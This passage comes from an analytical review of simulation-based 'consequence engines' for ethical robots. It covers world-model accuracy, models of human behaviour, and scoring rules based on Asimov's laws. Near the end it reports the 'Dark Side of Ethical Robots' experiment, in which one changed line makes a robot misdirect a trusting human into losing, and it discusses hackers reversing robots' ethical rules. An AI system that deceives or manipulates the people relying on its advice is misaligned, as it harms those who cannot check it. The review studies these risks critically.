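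The most relevant result for consequence engines comes from a safety test in which the team gave the policy instructions in scenes with a hazard and checked the generated videos for harmful behaviour. When the policy was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block, the video showed the gripper touching the hand. When it was told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, the video showed the robot closing the laptop on the scissors. The team then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things. Neither the NAO program nor Stage could have predicted this, because neither contained hands or scissors. But these are only examples, and the team does not report how often the simulator showed a safe movement when the real robot would have hit the hand, which is the number a robot relying on the simulator would need most.

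### What the agreement figures measure

Most studies summarize how well the model matches reality in one or two figures. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted and real success rates follow a straight line, with 1 for a perfect fit. The other common figure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures errors in how the model ranks the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these gaps over all policies. A model that ranks every policy correctly scores 0.

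For the best Gemini policy under the changed conditions, the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06. Later studies report better figures. In *ProWorld* (2026), a model that predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the video reached a correlation of 0.95 with real success rates, over three policies and four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for its own model, HF-WM, over six policies that were each tested in the same 90 sessions. GPT-5, rather than people, judged success from the generated videos. These results are impressive, but a correlation over six policies rests on only six points.

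Predictions can also correlate highly with real results and still contain errors that would matter to a consequence engine. If three policies succeed 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the time and a model predicts 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the correlation is exactly 1. Similarly, the predicted success rates for the Gemini policies were all lower than the real ones. Such underestimates are harmless when choosing between policies, but they would matter to a robot deciding whether a rescue was likely to work.

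A worse problem is that a model can predict a policy's average success rate correctly and still be wrong about individual attempts. Suppose a policy tries a task ten times and succeeds in the first five attempts, while the model predicts success in the last five. The predicted and real success rates are both 50 per cent, but every prediction is wrong. This doesn't matter to someone choosing between policies, but a consequence engine compares single actions in a single scene, so it can't rely on averages. It needs what *Learning What Actions Change* calls action fidelity, which means that a change in the robot's movements produces the right change in the predicted outcome. A model that always predicted the most common result would be right most of the time but useless for choosing between actions.

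The way researchers feed the robot's movements to the model affects how closely its results match the real ones. *OSCAR* (2026) tested three ways of doing this on 65 sessions with seven policies. A drawing of the robot's skeleton in each frame gave the closest match, ahead of a detailed 3D rendering of the robot and a compressed code for its movements.

The usual figures also leave out the risk of harm. The goal in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) is a model that preserves the ranking of policies, their success rates and their "risk profile". But its central measure is the correlation between success rates, which does not distinguish a policy that fails by dropping a cup on the table from one that fails by dropping it on somebody's foot.

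### Models that predict success when the robot fails

Learned world models tend to show the robot lifting an object even when the gripper misses it, an error that matters a great deal for safety. The ProWorld developers call this an interaction hallucination. In a test case from *MiraBench* (2026), the description given to the model stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a smooth, realistic video of a clean lift, with no visible flaw that might have warned an observer. *MiraBench* attributes this to the training data, which consisted mostly of successful attempts.

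*DreamTrue* (2026) compared the success rates that models predicted for four policies with those measured in a conventional simulator, across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. A line fitted to the existing models' predictions gave a policy that never succeeds a success rate of 8.7 per cent, because those models showed failed grasps as successful. Further training on the results of altered movements cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. On a real robot, the reality gap would add further error.

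Training a model to expect more failures can also go wrong. If the model predicts failure for everything, the robot gets as stuck as it does when the model looks too far ahead. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a test in which every recording of a robot whose movements had been disturbed was labelled a failure, including 580 in which the robot had succeeded. The model became less optimistic but worse at telling success from failure. The gap between its scores for successful and failed actions was only 0.103, against 0.282 for the paper's own method, which checks what happened in each case.

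In the hole scenario, a model trained mostly on successful rescues might predict that the robot reaches the human in time when it would arrive two seconds late. Under the 2014 rule, the robot would choose that action and give up its own safety for a rescue that fails. A designer could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed margin from every prediction, since the Veo simulator erred the other way and predicted too little success.

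The Veo simulator had other faults. It simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. Its videos lasted 8 s, barely longer than the shortest look-ahead in the corridor, and the team still aims to generate consistent videos of a minute or longer. Speed is also an obstacle to using such a model on board a robot. Between two decisions of the corridor robot, a model that generated video in real time could simulate half a second in total, whereas Stage simulated 300 s.

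### From better predictions to better actions

Realistic video is a poor guide to whether a model helps a robot act. *World-in-World* (2025) connected various video models to the same planner, which proposes actions, simulates them and revises the plan, much as a consequence engine does. Over four tasks, it found large gaps between how good the videos looked and how often the robot succeeded. More training on recordings with actions and more computing time for each decision both helped. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), also questions whether a better score for video quality means a better simulator. One reason, explained in another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), is that when a robot acts on its own predictions, small errors can accumulate over repeated steps until control breaks down.

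Checking predictions before acting is useful because a robot's own model sometimes correctly predicts that an action will fail. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a model that both chooses a robot's movements and predicts the video that will follow. In 19 of 20 failures drawn at random from tests in tidy, familiar scenes, the model had correctly predicted what happened, including the failure. For example, it predicted that the robot would drop an object beside its target, and the robot did. A consequence engine could have rejected those actions, but the system did not use its predictions this way. In scenes that the developers had altered at random, 13 of 20 failures came from the model misinterpreting the changed scene. Either its prediction was wrong, or the robot reached for the wrong object and the model predicted that it would. An engine relying on such predictions would have approved many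 of the bad actions. The samples are small, but they suggest that a consequence engine would help less in unfamiliar scenes, even though robots need it more there.

There is little direct evidence that robots do better when they choose actions by prediction. *World Models Dream of Success* tested the method closest to a consequence engine, which generates several candidate actions, simulates each one and carries out the best. The paper's improved model predicted failures better, but choosing actions with it had no statistically established benefit. The hardware tests used only one robot and two objects, so a larger trial might find a benefit.

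A fair test would run two robots, one that simulates its options and one that acts directly, through the same tasks in the same conditions and compare their success at each skill. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of existing benchmarks, found none that does this for learned world models. The corridor experiment made a similar comparison in 2018, but with a hand-written simulator and a weak baseline.

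## Predicting what people will do

A consequence engine can run a copy of another robot's code, as it did in the corridor. For the engine to work among people, designers have to write down how they expect people to behave, because there is no code to copy. In the Bristol experiments, this description was always short.

### The model of the human in each experiment

The simplest model treats a person as an object that keeps its present speed and direction. Roboticists call this a ballistic model, after the flight of a thrown ball. Winfield describes the proxy humans in the hole experiment this way. The model in the corridor experiment added only one assumption, that the others turn aside when an obstacle comes close.

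In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum's team concede that human behaviour is "vastly more complex" than that of their proxies, which they liken to people absorbed in their smartphones. They defend the simple model by citing Dirk Helbing's group, who simulated pedestrians on a pavement and crowds escaping in a panic with simple rules. This is a reasonable defence for a first experiment, but rules that reproduce the flow of a crowd may still fail to predict which way one person will turn in the next three seconds.

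The models for the humanoid NAO robots contained a little more:

| | Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017 | Bremner and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Straight line to the goal | Straight line to the goal, around known obstacles |
| Goal | The table closest to the direction of gaze | The object closest to the line of travel |
| Knowledge of danger | Not modelled | Does not know which objects are dangerous |
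| Meeting the robot | Stops within 0.5 m | Stops within 0.5 m |
| Wishes | Wants the robot to obey orders | Not modelled |

The 2017 model also assumed that the human was less safe the closer it came to the dangerous table.

Inferring the goal from gaze worked because the experimenters had programmed both robots to turn their heads towards their current goal. But people look at many things they are not walking towards. If a person on the way to table B glanced at table A, the robot would predict that they were going to A and plan to block the wrong path.

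The 2019 robot instead extended a line in the person's direction of travel and chose the nearest object, so a glance could not mislead it. But both methods assume that the person is heading for one of the objects on the robot's list. They would predict A or B even for somebody walking to the door. With only two possible goals, random guesses would be right half the time, so the correct guesses in these experiments are weak evidence that the methods would work in a furnished room.

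A robot that assumes people don't know about a danger is cautious, because it never relies on them to protect themselves. But it would also step in front of an electrician every time she walked to a live switchboard.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that the model of the human may be the hardest part of the ethical layer. They think it is manageable because the model needs to be only as complex as the robot and its job. They cite a model that shop robots use to decide when to approach a customer, and a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a patient is while it lifts them. The argument works for tasks in which the robot controls most of what happens, such as lifting, but is less convincing for a robot that shares a space with people. A hospital delivery trolley, for example, is a simple machine, but it will still meet children who run and patients who faint.

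### Is this a theory of mind?

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to understand and predict what others will do, usually by working out what they believe and want. Winfield argues that a consequence engine gives a robot a simple artificial theory of mind. Under his broad definition, an agent has one if it can explain and predict its own actions and those of others. He says he recognised the connection only after the experiments, none of which he had designed to test it.

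There are two main accounts of how people predict what others will do. According to "theory theory", people apply learned or innate rules about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they use their own mind as a model of the other person's. Winfield classes most of his robots as hybrids because they simulate themselves with a copy of their own controller but predict others with a simple rule, such as "keeps going straight".

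He acknowledges that the robots neither have emotions nor model them, and he is sure that none would pass the tests that David Premack and Guy Woodruff gave to chimpanzees in the 1970s. But he argues that a robot can have a machine counterpart of a simple belief, such as "the path on the left is safe", and that people also use very simple models of strangers on a pavement.

One way to test the claim is to ask whether the robots could represent a false belief. In the standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look, which requires keeping track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. The 2017 NAO robot could not do this, since its model contained only one version of the arena and no information about what the human knew. The 2019 robot treated every human as unaware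 of the danger, including those who knew about it.

The Bristol robots came closest to modelling what another agent knows in an extension that Winfield describes in a few lines. The robot calls out "danger!", and if the proxy human answers "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of that human from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it walk on. The robot can therefore revise its belief about what the human knows, but that belief has only two possible values and the revision depends on a set phrase.

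In an outside review, *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) compared seven robot designs and were more generous to Vanderelst and Winfield's. They credited it with handling false beliefs, on the grounds that the robot infers mental states by simulation. That is hard to reconcile with the robot's model, which contains a goal, a stopping distance, a measure of safety and a wish to be obeyed, but no beliefs. Their table also lists the design as lacking proactive behaviour, although the robot's main achievement was to intervene before the human reached danger.

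Winfield's own example of false belief is an experiment in which two robots approached each other and each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on. These robots had false beliefs, but the children's test measures the ability to recognise a false belief in somebody else.

Winfield's best evidence comes from an experiment on imitation, in which one robot watched another drive to a goal and then copied it. When the first robot made a detour although its direct path was clear, the observer inferred that the detour was deliberate and copied it. When an obstacle blocked the direct path, the observer inferred that the detour had been necessary, and drove straight to the goal. It made these inferences by simulating what it would have done itself. This comes closer to understanding a robot's action than extrapolating its path in a straight line does. However, the two robots were of the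 same kind, and Winfield warns that a robot that can predict itself cannot necessarily predict other agents.

These gaps affect safety. The NAO rescue works only if the human stops when the robot steps in front of it, but a frightened person might back away, and a person in a hurry might walk round the robot. People also change their minds. Three seconds after turning by 20 degrees, someone walking at 1.4 m/s is about 1.5 m from where a ballistic model puts her. Repeating the loop with fresh data corrects the prediction, but by then the robot may already have set off for the wrong place. Vanderelst and Winfield's architecture was meant to predict people's emotions as well, but their robots did not.

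### A robot that guesses where a person is going

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, used a similar design at the University of Extremadura in Spain, and tested it partly on real people. Their robot, Shadow, finds people and objects with its own camera and a laser scanner, so it does not depend on motion capture. It checks for danger in four steps:

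1. It treats every object in the person's field of view as a possible destination.
2. For each destination, it plans the path it would take itself, but uses only the objects the person could see. Because it cannot tell whether the person is looking up or down, it repeats this for several heights of gaze.
3. It simulates the person walking along that path in the full scene, including the objects they could not see. If the person hits something, the robot marks the intention as dangerous.
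4. It simulates its own possible actions and looks for one that makes the collision disappear. The only action available to it is to drive to an object, where the person will see it and walk around it.

In steps 2 and 3, the robot keeps two versions of the room, the real one and the one the person sees. The Sally-Anne test requires this distinction, which the NAO robots lacked.

In the first experiment, run in a simulator, a person walked to a couch while a ball lay on the floor. The team ran it 180 times with different positions for the robot, the person and the ball, and discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the other 167, the robot judged the danger correctly 79.64 per cent of the time. All of its errors were false alarms, which the team attributes mainly to inaccurate shapes in the internal simulator and noise in the laser measurements. After detecting a collision,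 the robot took about 0.75 s on average to find an action.

The published rates imply about 54 real dangers and 34 false alarms, so the robot raised an alarm in roughly 30 per cent of the harmless cases. Zapata and colleagues consider it more important that the robot missed no danger, which is sensible for a caregiving robot. But with only about 54 dangers, a true miss rate of up to 5 per cent could still produce no misses. The results also leave out 13 discarded runs, and if the ball was in the person's way in any of them, the robot missed a danger. In about 15 per cent of the runs where the robot detected a collision, it found no action that would prevent it.

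The simulated person always walked straight to the couch at 0.5 m/s, and the team assumed that people always choose the risky path. The experiment therefore tested whether the robot could recognise a collision on a path, but not whether it could tell which of several destinations a person had in mind.

In the second experiment, six people who did not know about the problem steered the simulated person with a joystick. They could not see the ball, but all six avoided it once the robot appeared. In the third, five people crossed a real room towards a chair while reading a sheet of paper. The researchers had told them to ignore a backpack lying in the way and had not mentioned the robot. Each time, Shadow drove up to the backpack, and the walker continued to the chair without stumbling.

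These eleven people reacted to the robot much as its model predicted. However, the team reports no runs without the robot, so it is unclear how many of the five walkers would have stumbled over the backpack. The robot surprised the walkers to varying degrees, whereas the simulated person in step 4 calmly plans a new path. A frail person who is startled might fall. Zapata and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn from people's reactions to move more smoothly and startle them less.

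### Forecasting the paths of real pedestrians

Other researchers train programs on recordings of real pedestrians. A common test uses the ETH and UCY datasets, which contain overhead video of people walking in Zurich and Cyprus. The program receives 3.2 s of a person's path and predicts the next 4.8 s. Researchers report the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the final displacement error, which is the distance between them at the end of the predicted path.

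Many of these programs produce twenty predictions for each person, and researchers score only the closest. This rewards a program for covering the likely possibilities, but it makes the errors look small, because a robot choosing its next move does not know which prediction will be right. For example, a program that knows only a person's speed could predict twenty straight paths, 5 degrees apart. If the person keeps walking straight in any direction within that 95-degree arc, one of the paths will end within about 22 cm of them after 5 m.

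A robot could simulate its actions against every path a person might take, but this would require a lot of computation. Testing the 2014 robots' 30 actions against 20 possible paths for one person would take 600 simulations, twenty times their budget. A second person with 20 possible paths would raise this to 12,000 if the robot checked every combination. The robot would also need to know how likely each path was, or it would give a sudden leap to the left the same weight as a normal step forward.

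### When two robots predict each other

All these models predict the person first and then choose the robot's action. This causes trouble when the other agent is doing the same.

Winfield tested this with two robots that drove towards each other, each with a consequence engine that predicted the other would keep going straight. In four of five runs they passed without difficulty, usually because one turned first, which gave the other a clear path. In the fifth, both turned towards each other at the same moment and had to change course again, doing a brief "dance" like two people in a corridor before they got past. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (Winfield and Blackmore, 2021) gives the rate as one time in five, but five runs are too few to establish a rate. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 70 per cent.

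The corridor team foresaw that two robots using its engine, which was not designed for several robots to use at once, could oscillate between dodging and heading for their goals. In principle, neither would arrive, or they would end up in an unsafe situation. The team expected noise, the small random differences between real robots, to end the oscillation. It did so in the one dance that Winfield observed, but a designer can't guarantee how long this will take or how close the robots will come to each other in the meantime.

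A more sophisticated model would not necessarily help. If each robot simulated the other's consequence engine as well as its movements, each would predict that the other was about to dodge, and both would drive straight on. The robots need a way to coordinate, such as a rule that everyone keeps to the left or a radio message that announces the next move. People already have habits like keeping to one side, which a robot could learn to follow.

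### The freezing robot

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described a different failure in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), in which a robot had to cross a dense crowd. If a robot predicts where each person will go as though the robot were not there, the predicted positions can fill the whole width of its path. The planner then finds no safe way through, and the robot stops or takes a long detour, although a human would have walked through without much trouble.

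A robot can get stuck even if it predicts perfectly where each person would walk in an empty corridor. Suppose two people are walking side by side towards the robot with a 60 cm gap between them. The robot is 40 cm wide and must leave 20 cm on either side, so it needs 80 cm and predicts that it can't get through. In reality, each person would probably move 10 cm aside as the robot came closer, which would leave enough room. Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the paths of the people and the robot together, so that the prediction includes how they make room for each other.

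The corridor engine was open to this failure. It simulated the other robots' avoidance, but they made room only when a few centimetres away, well inside the 22 cm limit at which the engine rejected an action. The team's preliminary tests suggested that the robot could not get through with a safety distance much above 20 cm. A shorter look-ahead time helps when distant dangers rule out every action, but it would not help here because the obstruction is directly ahead.

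A model that predicts everyone will make room is also risky, because the robot will drive at people who haven't seen it. The safe prediction depends on whether a particular person has noticed the robot, and neither NAO model includes this. Prediction would be harder still in combat, where civilians may panic and opponents may deliberately mislead the robot.

### What a proxy human can show

In the NAO experiments, the same researchers programmed the proxy human and wrote the model that predicted its behavior. The proxy's program made it stop 0.5 m from the robot, and the ethical robot predicted this because its model contained the same rule. Repeating the experiment therefore could not show whether people follow that rule.

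Such experiments can still show whether the engine runs fast enough, whether its predictions hold up with real motors and sensors, and whether the robot chooses the action its designers intended. Researchers can send a proxy towards danger repeatedly without hurting anyone. They can also discover behaviour that nobody programmed, such as the dance between the two robots.

They cannot show how often real people would stop for a small humanoid robot rather than step round it. To find out, researchers could put people in front of the robot near a harmless object, record what they do and compare it with the predictions. Zapata and colleagues made a small start on this with five walkers.

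People also try to predict what the robot will do. Winfield gives the example of an elderly woman who may misunderstand how her care robot works, and who may stop trusting it if it does something that makes no sense to her. He proposes that the robot use its simulations to answer questions such as "What would you do if I fell down?" Her expectations of the robot would affect whether she steps aside, stops or argues with it, but a proxy human has no such expectations.

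## Scoring the outcomes and choosing an action

A simulation can predict that the human will finish at table A and the robot at table B, but somebody has to decide whether that is better or worse than the other way round. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that this scoring step, which reduces several predictions to one number, determines which ethical rules the robot follows. In the worked example of the hole, the researchers made up the danger scores by hand, but a robot that compares 30 actions twice a second needs a formula to calculate them.

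### The 2014 robot and its dilemma

Winfield and colleagues used potential functions, a common tool in robot navigation. A potential function gives every point on the floor an imaginary height, and the robot heads downhill. The first function sloped towards the robot's goal. The second was stronger and sloped towards any other robot that the simulation showed coming to harm, but was flat when no other robot was in danger. The engine added the two at each grid point to get a basic score for driving there, and then took account of the danger that the simulation predicted for each robot.

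The researchers say that the second function was not strictly necessary but made the robot react much faster. They added no penalty for coming close to other robots. Such a penalty would have hindered the rescue, in which the robot drives so close to the proxy human that the proxy detects it with infrared sensors and turns aside.

In the first trial, the ethical robot was alone, and the researchers chose its start and goal so that the first function by itself would have led it straight into the hole. It drove round the hole every time. In the second trial, a proxy human drove towards the hole. In the run the researchers describe, the ethical robot set off for its goal, changed course at 4 s when the simulation showed the proxy falling in, and reached the proxy at 5.6 s. The proxy turned away, and the ethical robot arrived at its goal at 14.8 s. The ethical robot rescued the proxy in every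 run, but the researchers do not say how many runs they did.

The third trial added a second proxy. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it. The ethical robot saved at least one proxy in 19 of 33 runs (about 58 per cent), including 3 runs (9 per cent) in which it saved both. It saved neither in the other 14.

The failures occurred because both proxies were equally close to danger, so the scores did not favor either one. The engine also runs again every half second with no record of which proxy the robot was heading for, so the robot could change its choice each time. In Robohub's *experiments designing an ethical robot*, Winfield describes a run with "really great dithering" in which the robot saved neither.

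The successes came from noise in the robots' starting positions and times, which usually brought one proxy within the engine's 10 s prediction range slightly before the other. A proxy moving at 7 cm per second covers 3.5 cm between two runs of the engine, so if one proxy was slightly ahead, the engine sometimes predicted danger for that one alone, and the robot set off to save it. Once that proxy had turned away, the situation was like the second trial, and the robot could save the other one too if there was time.

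The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the proxies because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to let engineers decide whose life counts for more. But leaving the rule out was also a decision, and the robot saved neither proxy in 14 of 33 runs. A program that picked one proxy at random and stuck to its choice would favour neither and, judging by the second trial, would probably have saved at least one almost every time.

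### Turning distance into a score

For the next experiments, the group moved to humanoid NAO robots, which are better suited to studying how people and robots interact. Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, reports that Vanderelst rebuilt the whole engine from the ground up, because the two kinds of robot have almost nothing in common. The new engine scored outcomes differently. It took the final position that the simulation predicted for each robot, measured its distance *d* in metres from the dangerous table, and calculated a safety score:

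*safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(d − t)))*

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The score reaches one half at distance *t*, and *b* sets how steeply the curve rises. Vanderelst and Winfield arbitrarily set *b* to 10 and *t* to 0.25, and they report that other values gave similar results.

| Distance from danger | Safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
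| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.50 m | 0.92 |
| 1.00 m | 1.00 |

The robot treats the human as in danger if their score is below 0.75. The curve reaches 0.75 at 0.25 + (ln 3)/10, or about 0.36 m, so the human counts as in danger if they end the simulation within about 36 cm of the dangerous table. Beyond half a metre the curve is almost flat, so someone standing 60 cm from the danger scores 0.97, nearly the same as someone on the other side of the arena.

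The scale does not fit the way the robots moved. Both NAOs stopped half a metre short of any table they walked to, where the score is a safe 0.92. But the simulation assumed that an unobstructed path ended at the destination itself, where the score is 0.08. If "destination" meant the table, then by this formula the proxy human was in danger only in the simulation. The mismatch did not matter in the experiment, where the danger was only a label, but in a building where the hazards were real it would make the robot intervene when people were safe.

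### Asimov's laws in four experiments

Vanderelst and Winfield used the score to make the robot follow all three of Asimov's laws. These require it to prevent harm to humans, to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The researchers gave the laws no special moral status and chose them because Asimov wrote them for robots, whereas general theories such as utilitarianism would need adapting. They also cite the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who reject the laws because they can conflict with one another.

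Each of the four experiments tested one part of this ranking. The program stayed the same, and only the robots' goals, the order and the dangerous table changed.

| Experiment | Situation | What the ethical robot did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Its own goal, B, is dangerous; the human stands still | Went to A instead |
| 2. Obedience | As above, but the human orders it to B | Went to B |
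| 3. Human safety | The human walks to dangerous A; the robot's goal is B | Cut the human off, then went to B |
| 4. Safety against orders | As in 3, but the human has ordered it to B | Cut the human off, then obeyed |

In the third experiment, the ethical robot came closer to the dangerous table than the human did, so it put the human's safety ahead of its own. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint of the work, adds a control to the fourth experiment. When the researchers made B the dangerous table instead of A, the human was no longer walking into danger and the robot went straight to B as ordered, so it disobeyed only when the human's safety required it.

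The second experiment shows a weakness in the laws themselves, which let anyone who can speak to a robot order it to wreck itself. The robot followed a spoken order to walk to B, even though the first experiment had shown that it could detect the danger there.

### Does the formula produce these results?

The formula in the journal article, which does not account for the fourth experiment, gives each action a desirability, *D*. If the human's safety score is 0.75 or less, *D* equals that score. If it is higher, *D* depends on the robot's own safety score, *e*, and on obedience, *o*, which is 1 if the action carries out an order, −1 if it ignores one, and 0 if there is no order. The robot switches to the action with the highest *D* only if that value is at least 0.2 above the next highest. This margin is meant to stop noise from making the robot flip between two almost equal actions.

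The formula for the second case also contains 0.75, but the symbol in front of it is garbled in the electronic text of the article's in-press copy. It could be a minus sign, which gives *D = e + o − 0.75*, or a multiplication sign, which gives *D = e + 0.75 × o*. Both versions fit the first two experiments. In the second experiment, for example, the version with the multiplication sign gives 0.83 for obeying the order to walk into danger and 0.25 for refusing and staying safe.

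In the fourth experiment, if the robot obeys and walks to B, the human reaches the dangerous table, and *D* is 0.08. If the robot cuts the human off, it disobeys, so *o* is −1. The score table gives the best possible score for this rescue, assuming the robot itself stays perfectly safe. Its last row uses the preprint's formula, explained below.

| Formula | Obey, and the human reaches the danger | Disobey, and rescue the human | Predicted choice |
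|---|---|---|---|
| Article, minus sign | 0.08 | −0.75 | Obey |
| Article, multiplication sign | 0.08 | 0.25 | Obey, because the lead of 0.17 is below the margin |
| Preprint | 0.08 | 1.00 | Rescue |

With the minus sign, the robot would rank disobeying an order below letting the human come to harm. It would also fail the third experiment, because the rescue would again lead by at most 0.17. With the multiplication sign, the robot would rank the rescue first in the fourth experiment but would not carry it out.

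The preprint has a simpler formula. If the human is safe and has given no order, the total is the human's safety score plus the robot's. Otherwise, it is the human's score alone. The margin also differs, and the robot steps in if the highest and lowest totals are more than 0.2 apart. These rules give all four reported results. In the first experiment, the safe table scores about 2.0 and the dangerous one 1.08. In the second, both tables score the same, so the ethical layer does not interfere and the robot carries out its order. In the third and fourth, any rescue scores far more than letting the human reach the danger.

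If the margin is defined as in the preprint, the article's formula with a multiplication sign also gives the fourth result, provided that the rescue keeps the robot more than about 41 cm from the danger. The most likely explanation is therefore that the robots behaved as reported and the article describes their program inaccurately. Vanderelst and Winfield deposited the program in Zenodo, a public archive, and the line that calculates *D* would show whether this is right. The preprint also misstates the speed below which a human counts as standing still. It gives 0.05 m/s, but the proxy never walked faster than about 0.03 m/s, so the robot would never have considered an interception. The article gives 0.005 m/s.

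Another fault in the article's formula, whichever symbol is right, is that its two cases use different scales. An action that leaves the human 30 cm from the danger, still inside the danger zone, has a *D* of 0.62. An action that brings them well clear of the danger but disobeys an order has a *D* of at most 0.25. The robot would therefore choose the first action, which leaves the human in danger. The preprint's formula avoids this, because every outcome with the human safe scores above 0.75 and every outcome with the human in danger scores 0.75 or less.

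### Saving the person who needed it least

In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield also tested the better formula with two proxy humans, sending them to different tables, both dangerous. The program added up the two humans' safety scores. Vanderelst and Winfield thought it reasonable to save the human closest to danger first and then, if possible, the other. To their surprise, the robot went to the slower one, who had more time. When they set the two proxies to the same speed and ran ten more trials, it still went to whichever happened to be slightly slower.

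Suppose the robot could stop the slow human 90 cm from danger or the fast one 45 cm from danger. The person it leaves behind scores 0.08 either way, so the totals for the humans are about 1.07 and 0.96. The robot chooses the slow human because it can stop them further from danger. The score ignores the fact that the slow human could have waited, because the engine scores one action at a time, not a plan to save one human and then the other.

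Adding the scores also creates a problem with the safety threshold. Taken literally, the rule treats the humans as safe when their combined score is above 0.75, and one safe human is enough to exceed that. The robot would then start factoring in its own safety while the other human was still walking into danger.

The robot in this test at least made a decision, unlike the 2014 robot when it dithered. The article's margin would not have helped if two rescues had scored the same or almost the same, because neither would lead by 0.2 and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing. The preprint's margin lets the robot act because it compares the best action with the worst, but small changes in the scores could still make the robot switch back and forth between the rescues.

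### Comparing one measure at a time

Bremner and colleagues gave up the single score, although they acknowledge that it is quick to compute and easy to tune. Their 2019 robot compares two actions on these measures, in this order:

1. how far the human ends up from danger;
2. how close the robot gets to its objective;
3. how far the robot ends up from danger;
4. how long the robot would wait at the interception point or, if the human is already close to danger, how far it would have to walk.

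The robot considers a measure only if the two actions are equal on all the measures above it. The first three measures correspond to Asimov's laws. The second can only apply to objectives that a human has ordered, since in one experiment the robot gave up its own objective to avoid danger. The fourth concerns how likely the action is to succeed in practice. A robot that arrives early can cope with errors in the predicted paths, and a robot that walks less is less likely to fall over.

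Two actions would rarely score exactly the same, so each of the first three measures has a threshold. If both actions meet it, the robot treats them as equal and moves on to the next measure. If only one meets it, the robot chooses that one, and if neither does, it chooses the better one. Bremner and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 m for both kinds of danger and at 0.5 m for reaching the objective. In their experiments, a robot counted as having met danger if it came within 1 m of the dangerous object, so the 1.5 m threshold left half a metre for errors in the simulation. Their manuscript prints the inequalities for this rule the wrong way round, which would make the robot prefer the action that leaves the human nearer the danger, but the accompanying text and the experiments make the intended meaning clear.

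A fixed threshold also prevents circular comparisons. Suppose the rule instead treated distances as equal when they differed by less than 20 cm. Three actions leave the human 100, 115 and 130 cm from danger, and the robot is safest in the first and least safe in the third. The first beats the second, because the human's distances count as equal and the robot is safer. The second beats the third for the same reason. But the third beats the first, because a 30 cm difference is too large to ignore. Each action loses to another, so there is no best one, and Bremner and colleagues' software would treat the rule as inapplicable and make no choice.

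However, the robot can't make trade-offs. If one rescue leaves the human 1.40 m from danger and destroys the robot, and another leaves the human 1.35 m away and the robot unharmed, it chooses the first to gain 5 cm. Above 1.5 m, extra distance doesn't affect the choice. Bremner and colleagues note that the thresholds encode part of the robot's ethics, since raising the threshold for danger to itself makes the robot more inclined to protect itself. It is easier to argue about whether 1.5 m from danger is far enough than about whether *b* should be 10.

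### Changing one line

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* uses a two-button game, modelled on a swindler's shell game, to show how much a robot's behaviour depends on the scoring. The robot, which alone knows the correct button, can walk to either one, point at either one, or do nothing. The engine scores both agents with the NAO sigmoid, based on their distance from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield built three versions of the robot that differ in a single line of code.

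| Robot | Score it maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's | Does nothing | Points out the correct button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | Its own | Takes the correct button and blocks the human | Takes the correct button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | The human's, with a minus sign | Points at the wrong button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

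The researchers repeated each situation three times. The aggressive robot gained nothing by its behaviour and never went to the correct button itself. Like the ethical robot, it predicted that the human would follow its advice, but it used this prediction to make the human lose.

The 2016 preprint concludes that engineers cannot prevent such misuse alone and that regulation and law are needed. By the 2018 paper, Vanderelst and Winfield had become more pessimistic. They describe three risks. An unscrupulous manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated in its diesel emissions tests. Where owners can adjust a robot's ethical settings, they or a technician could choose harmful ones, by mistake or on purpose. Most seriously, in their view, hackers could change the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars and turn them into weapons. Encryption,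 or requiring each robot to confirm its rules with a secure server, would not stop the most determined attackers, who might steal the keys. They conclude that these risks raise "serious doubts over the wisdom" of putting ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars.

The experiment supports less than this. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", since helping and harming someone require the same predictions. But the same is true of any machine that predicts what people will do and scores the results. A driverless car without an ethical layer still has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, and an attacker who reversed its penalty for collisions would have a weapon too. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that altering such a car would be far more difficult, because an ethical robot concentrates its behaviour in a few rules. Even if so,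 a few rules in one place are also easier to guard and inspect than penalties scattered through a large program.

The shell game also made deception easy because the proxy human was programmed to follow the robot's advice every time. A real player who had lost twice on that advice would probably start ignoring it. The aggressive robot is a greater danger to people, such as patients, who can't check its advice or who rely on it for other reasons.

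### Is scoring the same as moral judgement?

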